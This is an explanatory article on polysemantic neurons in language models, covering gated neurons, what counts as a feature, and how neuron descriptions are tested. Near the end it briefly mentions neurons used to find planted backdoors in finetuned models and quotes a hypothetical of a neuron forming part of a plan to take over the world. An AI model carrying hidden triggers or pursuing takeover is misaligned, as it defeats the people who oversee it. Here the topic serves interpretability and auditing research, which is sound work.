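# Polysemantic neurons in language models and how finely to define features

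## Neurons, activations and features

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. It does this by multiplying and adding, using billions of numbers, called weights, learned in training. Developers design the training process, but nobody decides what a particular weight is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a trained model compute.

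A neuron is a unit inside the model that outputs one number for each piece of text. In early image models, researchers found neurons that can be described in a word or two, such as those that respond to curves. They also found neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as one in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron is *monosemantic* if it responds to one thing and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things.

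Polysemantic neurons seemed to be the norm in language models. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote that neurons with one clean meaning seemed rare there, and suggested that models store more features than they have neurons, an idea called superposition. Much of the field then moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders, small separate networks that re-express a layer's activations in units meant to be easier to read. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are readable as they stand. Researchers outside Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, dispute how widely the claim holds. Some of the dispute is about evidence, but a good part is about what should count as "one thing".

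### How a layer reads and writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up each token's vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) in a table learned during training. That vector is the initial value of the token's *residual stream*, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

A layer makes two additions to the stream. Attention comes first and moves information between tokens. The word "bank" starts out with the same vector in every sentence, and attention is what lets a nearby "river" change it. Then comes the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two steps like this, where h is the stream as it enters the layer:

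h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Since every step only adds, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. That is very convenient for interpretability, because it makes sense to ask what one part contributed. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix to get a score for each possible next token. (Models also rescale the vector before each read. Barez and colleagues leave that out of their formulas for simplicity, and so do the ones below.)

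The MLP multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to the stream's length. Each entry in the middle list is a neuron, and its value on a given token is the neuron's *activation*.

### A gated neuron, worked through

In older designs each neuron takes one reading of the stream and cuts off anything negative, so its activation is zero or above. Many newer models use a gated design called SwiGLU instead; *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. A SwiGLU neuron has a gate vector g and an "up" vector u, both as long as the stream. If x is the stream vector, the activation is

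a = SiLU(g·x)(u·x)

The dot product g·x multiplies matching entries and adds the results. It is large when x contains a lot of the pattern g, near zero when the two are unrelated, and negative when x points the opposite way. SiLU (also known as Swish) is the function z/(1 + e^(−z)), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The neuron then multiplies its output vector w by its activation a and adds the result to the stream.

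In a toy example, the stream has only three numbers, x = (1, 2, 0), and the neuron has g = (1, 0.5, 0) and u = (0, −1, 1). The gate reading is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and SiLU(2) is about 1.76. The up reading is 0 − 2 + 0 = −2. The activation is the product of 1.76 and −2, or about −3.5. If the output vector is (0, 0, 1), the neuron lowers the third number of the stream by about 3.5.

Other values of x give the other combinations of signs:

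| Stream x | g·x | SiLU(g·x) | u·x | Activation a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1.76 | −2 | −3.52 |
| (1, 2, 4) | 2 | 1.76 | 2 | 3.52 |
| (−2, 2, 0) | −1 | −0.27 | −2 | 0.54 |
| (−2, 2, 4) | −1 | −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 |

The top two rows show why a gated neuron has two *poles*. The gate is equally open in both, but the up reading has changed sign, so the neuron pushes the stream equally hard in opposite directions on the two inputs. The inputs that produce the most positive activations (the positive pole) can be quite different from those that produce the most negative ones (the negative pole). Explaining what the neuron responds to may therefore require two answers, which is why Cammarata counts poles rather than neurons. Which pole is called positive is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both u and w swaps the poles' names without changing the neuron's effect on the stream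 (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*).

The bottom two rows sometimes matter, though they look negligible because SiLU never goes below about −0.28. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and looked closely at one neuron in its last layer. The neuron's output vector nearly matches the direction that makes "again" more likely as the next token. On 67.7% of tokens the gate reading was positive and the up reading negative, so the neuron made "again" less likely, most strongly where the next word was an adverb like "meanwhile" or "instead". The largest activations with both readings positive showed no obvious pattern. The cases with both readings negative, about 17% of the total, explained the neuron. In those cases it activated on words like "once", where "again" was a plausible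 next word. This pattern would not show up in a list of only the neuron's largest positive activations.

That is one neuron, which Gerstner and Schütze chose as a showcase, but there is some evidence that the small negative values matter more widely. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), researchers at MIT and Red Hat AI zeroed only the negative inputs to the nonlinearity in a small group of unusual neurons. The models' scores on grammar tests fell sharply. Doing the same to many more ordinary neurons left grammar largely intact.

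### Why neurons have a better claim than coordinates

The residual stream is also a list of numbers, but there is little reason to interpret them one at a time, because these numbers, the stream's coordinates, are close to arbitrary. Every part of the model reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. An engineer could rotate the stream, so that every coordinate becomes a mixture of the old ones, and build the opposite rotation into the matrices. The model would compute the same function with different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, 2023) did this to a trained model whose only coordinate-dependent step they had removed, and its error barely changed.

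The same change of coordinates fails on neurons, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. Suppose two ReLU neurons, an older kind that replaces negative values with zero, have values 3 and −3 before the nonlinearity. Afterwards they have 3 and 0. If we instead store their sum and difference, 0 and 6, the nonlinearity changes neither, and converting back gives 3 and −3 instead of 3 and 0. The architecture therefore singles out the neurons as separate units. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls this a privileged basis and says that it encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

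In practice stream coordinates aren't perfectly arbitrary either. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained a model with 1,280 coordinates and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of them took extreme values, which the rotation argument does not predict. They suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same small model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whose updates don't depend on that choice. The outlying coordinates appeared only with Adam. This suggests that they are a side effect of training, so their extreme values don't show that they have a meaning.

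Researchers therefore usually look in the stream for a *direction*, which is a fixed pattern across many coordinates. The vectors g, u and w above are directions in the stream. A layer's list of neuron activations also has directions, and a single neuron is the special case where the pattern has one nonzero entry.

### Three things that "feature" can mean

Broadly, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, but researchers use the word in at least three ways and don't always notice when they switch.

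Some researchers use "feature" to mean **a property that people can name**. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the activations encode. For the token "dog", these features might include "animal", "pet" and "has four legs".

Others use "feature" to mean **a direction in activation space**. On this view, each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. If "dog" is present with strength 2 and "plural" with strength 1, the vector is twice the "dog" direction plus the "plural" direction. Elhage and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis about how models represent features, but people often call the direction itself the feature.

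The third meaning is **a unit that the model uses in its computation**, whether or not anyone can name it. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, come close to this when they call features the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be split into simpler factors. *Toy Models of Superposition* similarly defines a feature as any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though it acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular.

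Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace part of the confusion to the use of "feature" for two things that philosophers distinguish. The *vehicle* is the thing inside the model that carries information, such as a neuron or a direction. The *content* is what the information is about, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Barez and colleagues try to combine these ideas by defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the model handles it.

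That works nicely when everything lines up. There are several ways it can fail to:

- A property can have a name and be readable from the activations while the model makes no use of it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that classifiers trained on activations find correlations and not necessarily causes.
- The model can use something that has no name in terms of the input. A Google DeepMind researcher, in the essay *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, gives the example of a counter that tracks how many times an internal procedure has run. It plays a simple role in the computation, but no list of texts that activate it would reveal what it is.
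- A direction can have a perfectly good name and still not be one of the model's units. The same essay imagines a model that stores coloured shapes using three colour features and three shape features. A method that looks for too many directions might return nine, "red circle" and "blue square" and so on, each easy to name, when the model works with six.
- A direction can also be only part of the story. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, and Barez and colleagues note that the model may represent refusal in other ways too.

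### Grain

Suppose a neuron activates on "poodle", "beagle" and "greyhound" and on nothing else. The neuron is monosemantic if "dog" may count as one feature, but it has three meanings if features have to be as narrow as breeds. The answer depends on the *grain*, which is how broad or narrow a property may be and still count as one feature. A neuron that activates on "poodle" and "invoice" is harder to call monosemantic, because almost the only property that covers both is something like "noun", which also covers thousands of words that don't activate the neuron.

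Grain also affects how often a feature is present. A feature is *sparse* if it is zero, or negligible, on most inputs. "Poodle" is sparser than "dog", which is sparser than "animal". Neurons can be sparse in the same sense. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

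Formal definitions don't remove the problem. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and if changing those activations alters the model's behaviour on both. Read strictly, this definition makes the dog neuron polysemantic, because a poodle and a beagle are distinct concepts. Tigges and colleagues accept that the label can depend on what one takes a single concept to be. Cammarata says the same is true of the estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in another Qwen model have one main job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct level of detail. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which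 is the real level, and a useful way to divide up a model may likewise depend on the purpose.

Researchers have to describe the parts of a model before that argument is settled. Sharkey and colleagues break the job into three steps: divide the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that the dog neuron responds to dogs, it should activate on "terrier" but not on "teapot", and removing it should make the model worse at text about dogs without affecting its performance on most other text. If the neuron also activates on "wolf", the description may be too narrow or the neuron may be the wrong unit to describe, and a list of the words that activate it isn't enough to determine which.

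## How to test a description of a neuron

To write and test a description such as "this neuron responds to dog breeds", researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the neuron's activations. They choose which activations to explain, write the description, and score it on text that the describer hasn't seen. The choices made at each step are a large part of why estimates of the share of readable neurons range from under 2% to about 90%.

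### Collecting activations

The text sample limits which of a neuron's responses a test can find. Suppose a neuron responds to dog breeds and to a chemical whose name appears once in ten million tokens. Gerstner and Schütze's sample of about 20 million tokens would contain the name about twice, so the neuron would probably look monosemantic. The name would appear about a thousand times in 10 billion tokens, the size of a corpus that Tigges and colleagues used.

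The description that seems to fit a neuron can also depend on the kind of text used. A neuron might seem to respond to court cases in a corpus of news, and to the keyword "case" in a corpus of code. Earlier work had found that explanations change with the dataset, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons.

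### Choosing which activations to read

Nobody can read billions of activations, so a natural place to start is the examples that activate the neuron most. These are often easy to describe, but they can mislead. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is about 9 on "poodle" and about 6 on "invoice". If "poodle" is common in the corpus, the top 20 examples will all be of "poodle", and a description based on them will miss "invoice".

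A neuron's top examples contain no near misses. If all 20 are about dogs, the describer can't tell whether the neuron responds to dogs, pets or animals without also seeing how it responds to a text about a cat or a wolf. A gated neuron can also have large negative activations, and examples chosen for the largest positive activations leave these out.

The obvious remedy is to also read texts that activate the neuron weakly and some that don't activate it at all. But then someone has to choose a cut-off for weak activations. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. A lower cut-off includes more related things like these, so the neuron seems to have more meanings.

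A cut-off can be a percentile or a fraction of the neuron's maximum activation, and the two can give very different results. In a million tokens, the top 3% is 30,000 tokens. A neuron that responds only to the Titanic might have 1,000 meaningful activations among them, and the other 29,000 would be noise. A neuron for plural nouns might have 100,000 meaningful activations, and the same cut-off would discard 70,000 of them. A cut-off at half the maximum avoids this problem, but it depends on the most extreme example in the corpus. Cammarata is wary of using one standard for all neurons and would rather judge each neuron by its own range.

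### The first automated scores

For most of the field's history, people wrote descriptions by hand, which is hopeless for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the job to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Their method has three steps:

1. **Explain.** As Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise it, an "explainer" model receives a series of tokens, each with the neuron's activation, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
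2. **Simulate.** A model that has the explanation but not the activations reads some text and estimates the neuron's activation on each token.
3. **Score.** The researchers compare the simulated activations with the real ones.

A natural measure for the last step is correlation, which is 1 when the simulated numbers rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones and about 0 when they are unrelated. Here is a toy case, in which the explanation is "dog breeds" but the neuron also responds to "invoice":

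| | The | poodle | chewed | the | invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.79, although the explanation misses one of the neuron's two meanings. If the text had no invoices, the score would be perfect. A high score therefore means that the explanation fits the strongest activations in that sample, but the explanation may still miss other meanings.

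Few of the explanations scored well. OpenAI's summary of the project, *language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Just over 1,000 of these neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Cammarata, who started the project, puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the project's most generous measure.

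A low score can come from the neuron itself, a poor explanation, or a simulator that applies a good explanation badly. Evidence at the time suggested that the 1.7% figure partly reflected the limits of the tools. OpenAI found that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, that more capable explainers got higher scores, and that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Bills and colleagues also noticed that many explanations were too broad.

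### A human rater

People also found neurons hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A blinded human rater scored the neurons on a rubric with a maximum of 14, and the median score was 0. According to Cammarata, a score of 0 means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

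Using a human rater avoids the problem of a weak simulator, but the score still depends on how much time the rater spends and which examples they see. A one-layer model is also an odd test case because its neurons have very little earlier computation to build on.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) attributes the field's preference for learned dictionaries, such as those of sparse autoencoders, largely to automated scoring, in which dictionary features received higher scores than single neurons.

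The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the rise from 1.7% in 2023 to Cammarata's estimate of 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The 1.7% is the share of neurons in GPT-2 XL whose explanations passed an automated test, while the 90% is the share of poles in Qwen3-32B that seemed to have one main job. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a comparison that at least keeps the model fixed. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The neurons are the same as in 2023, so most of that rise must come from better tools, a looser criterion, or both.

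### Testing what a neuron does

An explanation of what activates a neuron leaves out the effect the neuron has. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could add one to a count of sentences. Its activations would be the same in either case, so the explanation would get the same score.

Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, and an automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John". Cammarata ran into a similar problem with the Titanic neuron. Some of its activations seemed unrelated to ships until he noticed that the next word was "boat", which his tool had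 missed because it looked only at earlier words.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons in two ways. In the observational test, an explanation passes only if the neuron activates on all texts about the concept it names and on no others. An explanation that is too broad fails because the neuron doesn't activate on some of those texts, and one that misses a meaning fails because the neuron also activates on other texts. The intervention test checks whether the neuron carries information about the concept to the rest of the model, so that changing its activation changes how the model handles the concept. Even GPT-4's highest-confidence explanations had high error rates on the first test, and the neurons showed little or no causal effect on the second.

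"All and only" is a very strict standard that few ordinary words would meet. But the causal result is more worrying, because it suggests that a neuron can track a concept fairly well while the model relies on something else. The explanations also date from 2023, so the study is better evidence about that method than about what neurons can do.

### Goodfire's ablation

Tigges and colleagues list three ways neurons could have been useless as units of analysis. They might rarely have identifiable roles, they might take extreme values on too many kinds of input for a short description to cover, or no description might be precise enough to predict their activations. The team looked for each problem in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

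This is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A "shared" expert also runs on every token. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. In the ablation that raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations on each token, set the other 92.2% to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged.

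Loss, the usual measure of prediction error, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. If the loss is 2 before the ablation, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058, which means that the model typically gives the correct token about 6% less probability. This effect is not negligible, but it is small for an operation that removes over nine-tenths of the activations.

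The ablation supports concentrating on strong activations, since the weak ones add little to the average prediction, but it doesn't show that the strong ones are interpretable. A neuron that activates only on "poodle" and "invoice" is extremely sparse and still has two meanings. Bricken and colleagues even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable.

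This ablation also ranks different neurons on the same token, whereas a describer picks examples by ranking different tokens for the same neuron. If a neuron's activations are always small compared with its neighbours', the ablation may remove all of them, including those at the top of the describer's list. However, Tigges and colleagues report that a neuron has most of its influence on later layers when its activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its own values, which is closer to what a describer needs to know.

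Average loss can also hide damage to particular abilities. The paper discusses using double-negative activations, where the gate and up readings are both below zero, to restore the model's reasoning. A rule that keeps only the strongest activations would tend to remove these small values.

### Grouping a neuron's roles

Tigges and colleagues count a neuron's roles by looking at its connections to other neurons instead of comparing the texts that activate it. They build a small subcircuit for an activation by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use the output. They then cluster similar subcircuits into *modes*.

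If "poodle" and "beagle" reach the neuron by the same route and the same later neurons use the result, the two words belong to one mode. "Invoice" belongs to a second mode if it arrives by a different route and has different effects. The method can also group texts that look unrelated if the model handles them the same way. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, and the rest had a few. One neuron, for instance, responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

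This improves on asking whether a list of texts looks coherent, because the grouping depends partly on the model's own wiring. But no two subcircuits are identical, so someone still has to decide how similar they must be to count as one mode. A loose threshold would merge "dog" with "wolf", and a strict one would separate "poodle" from "beagle".

Clustering returns groups whatever data it is given, so a low count of modes has to be compared with a baseline. Tigges and colleagues use random directions. A random direction in a layer mixes many neurons in arbitrary proportions, and there's no reason to expect the mixture to have a role of its own. If random directions had as few modes as neurons do, the low count would be a product of the method. If neurons had fewer, that would show they are better units than arbitrary directions, but this is a fairly weak test, and learned directions would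 be a harder comparison.

### Goodfire's three tests of descriptions

Tigges and colleagues use descriptions written by AI agents, which run experiments on a neuron before summarizing it. This process is much more thorough than the single request that Bills and colleagues sent to GPT-4. Tigges and colleagues then test each description in three ways by giving it to another model.

**Detection** tests whether the description can identify passages that activate the neuron. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used this kind of test on a different model. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the neuron's top examples, then used only that description to sort 20 new examples, 10 active and 10 silent. It sorted 86.6% correctly, 43% better than for an ordinary model with the same loss. The ordinary model's score must therefore have been about 61%, not far above the 50% expected from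 guessing.

Tigges and colleagues report 95% accuracy in telling whether a neuron will activate, with random text as the contrast. That is an impressive sign that the descriptions are about the right subject, but random text is an easy contrast. A judge could tell passages about poodles from random ones with the description "poodles", "dogs" or "animals", because nearly all random passages have nothing to do with dogs. The test therefore gives little evidence of how specific a description should be. Passages about wolves and cats would be a much harder contrast.

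A judge with 95% accuracy can also be wrong about most of the passages it flags when activations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million passages activate the neuron, and the judge is wrong about 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest. It would correctly flag 950 passages and wrongly flag 49,950, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

**Simulation** is stricter, because the judge has to predict an activation for each token. Bills and colleagues mainly compared the simulated activations with the real ones, while Tigges and colleagues put the simulated activations into the model. They removed a neuron, which raised the loss, and then measured how much of this damage the simulated activations repaired. For the neuron's strong activations, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage that could be restored. If removing a neuron caused 10 units of damage and 8 of them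 were restorable, the simulation would repair about 5.8 units and leave 4.2.

This is arguably the best of the three tests, since it gives most weight to errors that affect the model's behavior. A description could be wrong about many activations that have no effect and still do well, as it should. The drawback is that the test also gives little weight to rare meanings, however strange or important they are.

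In a test with **written inputs**, the judge model reads the description and writes text that should activate the neuron. Some of these texts produced stronger activations than anything in the 10-billion-token corpus. This is good evidence that the described property activates the neuron, because a coincidence in the corpus would be unlikely to carry over to new text. The test can't show that nothing else activates the neuron. For example, if a neuron responds to both poodles and invoices but the description mentions only poodles, the judge will write about poodles and the test will miss the response to invoices.

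Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They hold that a neuron's important activations have a few roles and that a short description can cover them. The tests support this reasonably well for strong activations on ordinary text, in one model.

### Other models

Cammarata says that mixture-of-experts models seem roughly similar to dense models, which use the whole MLP for every token. *The Expert Strikes Back*, by Herbst, Wermter and Lee, gives some evidence against this. It compared the two types using classifiers that could read only a few neurons at a time, and found that expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic. The gap grew as the router chose a smaller share of the experts. If that is right, Goodfire picked a relatively easy model.

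A group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation on 23 open models, 17 of them dense, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They fixed the rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In all four dense families the share of neurons fell as models got bigger. In Google's Gemma 3 family it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose:

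| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The share matters more to someone describing one neuron, because it is also the average fraction of tokens on which a neuron is counted. As it falls, the average neuron has fewer activations to explain. But explaining one prediction depends more on the number of neurons, and 286,000 is a lot to examine for a single token.

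Even in the largest Gemma 3 model, the average neuron is among those needed on about one token in five. A phrase like "dog breeds" seems unlikely to cover that many tokens, though a description might still cover the ones on which the neuron activates most strongly.

The group also questions the 92.2% headline figure for Goodfire's own model, because it excludes the shared expert, which stayed fully switched on. With the shared expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. (The numbers fit a shared expert with 512 neurons, since 320 + 512 is 18% of 4,096 + 512.) But the 18% somewhat overstates how many neurons the model needs, because Goodfire never tried to remove any of the shared ones. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss. That is still sparse, and much sparser than the dense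 Gemma models.

Another of their checks tests how much of a neuron's apparent selectivity comes from the router. If a router sends mostly cooking text to one expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to be about cooking, because the expert receives little else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with groups from k-means, a standard algorithm for clustering similar vectors. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. This result may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the router's choice depends much less on the token and inneratom-ai hasn't run the check.

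The study measures only sparsity, so it does not test whether descriptions are accurate. The group plans a labelling study to check the 90% estimate directly.

### Rare inputs

People who want to interpret models for safety are often interested in unusual behaviour, and ordinary text contains very little of it. The LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that Goodfire's choice of text is therefore crucial. An explanation should help to predict what a model will do in new situations, and ideally it should be more informative than just reading the prompt. The post suggests testing neurons on several kinds of text:

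- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- gibberish
- "glitch" tokens, which set off strange behaviour
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise late in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts.

The objection is strong because both the ablation test and the simulation test depend on averages. If an ablation doubled the loss on one token in a thousand and left the rest unchanged, the average would rise by only about 0.1%. A neuron's role in responding to a jailbreak could disappear completely while barely changing the average. OpenAI gave a related warning in 2023 that even high-scoring explanations could do very badly on unfamiliar text because they describe only a correlation.

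Some evidence suggests that neurons are useful beyond ordinary text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons by what activates them and what they add to the model's output, and used them to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models, including backdoors, which only a particular trigger sets off. Researchers had planted those behaviours, and the auditor could compare each finetuned model with the original. Finding unplanted behaviours without the original model would be harder.

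Even tests on more varied text could miss some of a neuron's effects, because neurons act together. Neel Nanda told Hindustan Times that it may be possible to understand part of what a neuron does but hard to guarantee a complete picture. His example was a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with something representing socks. The description "pointed objects" could pass every test in this section without revealing the neuron's role in that plan.

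## Deciding what counts as one meaning

Imagine a neuron with 100 strong activations on record: 60 on violins, 25 on cellos, 10 on orchestras and 5 on tax law. A natural rule is that a neuron has one meaning if a single description covers at least 90% of its strong activations. Whether this neuron passes depends on which descriptions the rule allows:

| Description | Activations covered | One meaning? |
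|---|---|---|
| Violins | 60% | No |
| String instruments | 85% | No |
| Music | 95% | Yes |
| Anything people write about | 100% | Yes |

Suppose a neuron responds to text about several musical instruments. It has one meaning if a description may name a subject, such as music, but several if the description must name a particular instrument. The neuron's activations are the same in both cases, so the count depends on how finely meanings are defined.

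The last row shows that coverage alone is a poor rule, because a useful description also has to exclude things. "Anything people write about" covers random tokens just as well as the tokens that activate the neuron. "Music" is more informative. If 1% of the corpus is about music, about one in 100 random tokens would be about music, compared with 95 in 100 here. "Music" might still be too broad, since it implies that the neuron also activates on drums and flutes. If it doesn't, "string instruments and orchestras" is more accurate and covers the same 95 activations. But this description joins two topics with "and", and if a description could join any number of topics, every neuron would count as having one meaning.

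The cut-off for a strong activation matters too. Suppose the next 100 activations are slightly weaker, with 70 on music and 30 on carpentry. A cut-off low enough to include them lowers music's share to 165 out of 200, or 82.5%, and the neuron fails. It could also fail on the original 100 if the rule weighted each activation by its size. If activations averaged 9 on tax law and 3 on music, music would account for 285 of the total 330, or 86%.

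Whether two activations count as similar depends on the rule used to compare them. A rule based on subject groups "violins" with "cello", while a rule based on grammar groups "violins" with "taxes", because both are plural nouns. A rule based on the model's wiring, like the one Tigges and colleagues use to count modes, could group any of these words if the model handles them the same way.

A neuron has no definite number of meanings until someone chooses how finely to divide meanings, what cut-off to use and how to judge similarity. After that, the number is a matter of fact that other people can check.

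### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition model. In 2020 Cammarata, Chris Olah and others described it as responding to unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes their description, which lists cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs.

Cammarata had looked hundreds of times at the grid of images that activate this neuron. In a passage of the 2026 essay that thezvi quotes, he describes opening the grid again and wondering what one thing it might show. Within seconds he thought of a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

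A shared property that is found quickly deserves some suspicion, because almost any two things have something in common. Suppose a researcher considers 50 candidate properties, each with an independent 5% chance of fitting both groups of images by luck. The chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Finding a property that fits the images that suggested it is therefore weak evidence that the two groups share one meaning.

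Predicting new cases is a better test of a description. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also activates on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Unlike "cats and cars", "V shapes" gives a reason to expect the pool table. If the neuron activates on 1% of images, a random guess at what activates it would be right only about once in 100 tries.

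Correctly predicting that a neuron will be silent is weaker evidence of what it means. A neuron that is silent on 99% of images will probably be silent on a snail's shell whatever it means. Its silence on the dobermann's face that Hindustan Times mentions is more informative, because that is an animal's face, like the cat's. According to IBTimes UK, rounded shapes also push the neuron's activation in the opposite direction. This is more informative than silence, and the description "cats and cars" doesn't predict it.

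These cases are stronger evidence if Cammarata named them before checking the neuron's response. Someone who picks out the pointed images from a neuron's top images will find V shapes even if the description is wrong.

It also matters whether cats and cars contribute anything beyond their shape. A researcher could find out by varying the two things separately:

| | V shape | No V shape |
|---|---|---|
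| Cat or car | A cat's face from the front | A cat curled up asleep |
| Neither | The corner of a pool table | A snail's shell |

If only the V shape matters, the cat's face and the pool table should activate the neuron about equally, and the sleeping cat should not activate it at all. If the cat's face activates it much more than equally clear Vs on other objects, the neuron responds to something about cats too.

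Cammarata has moved some way towards this second possibility. In the first version of the essay, as quoted by thezvi, he wrote "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". According to Head Topics, he revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. On the revised account, the 2020 paper was right about what activates the neuron but wrong that the combination was arbitrary. The account would be more convincing if it also explained the cat legs, which are not obviously V-shaped.

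Cammarata says other neurons become clearer when he tries to describe them without groups of nouns. By his count, InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He also describes a neuron in a frontier language model that activated mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses containing Base64, which encodes data as strings of letters and digits. When he decoded the strings, he found "pr" words. This is in one way better evidence than the V shape, because decoding Base64 is mechanical and leaves little room for creative interpretation.

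### The 90% estimate

Cammarata's estimates for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cammarata sorts its neuron poles into three groups:

- about 90% have one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7% have two related jobs
- about 2–4% are not yet understood.

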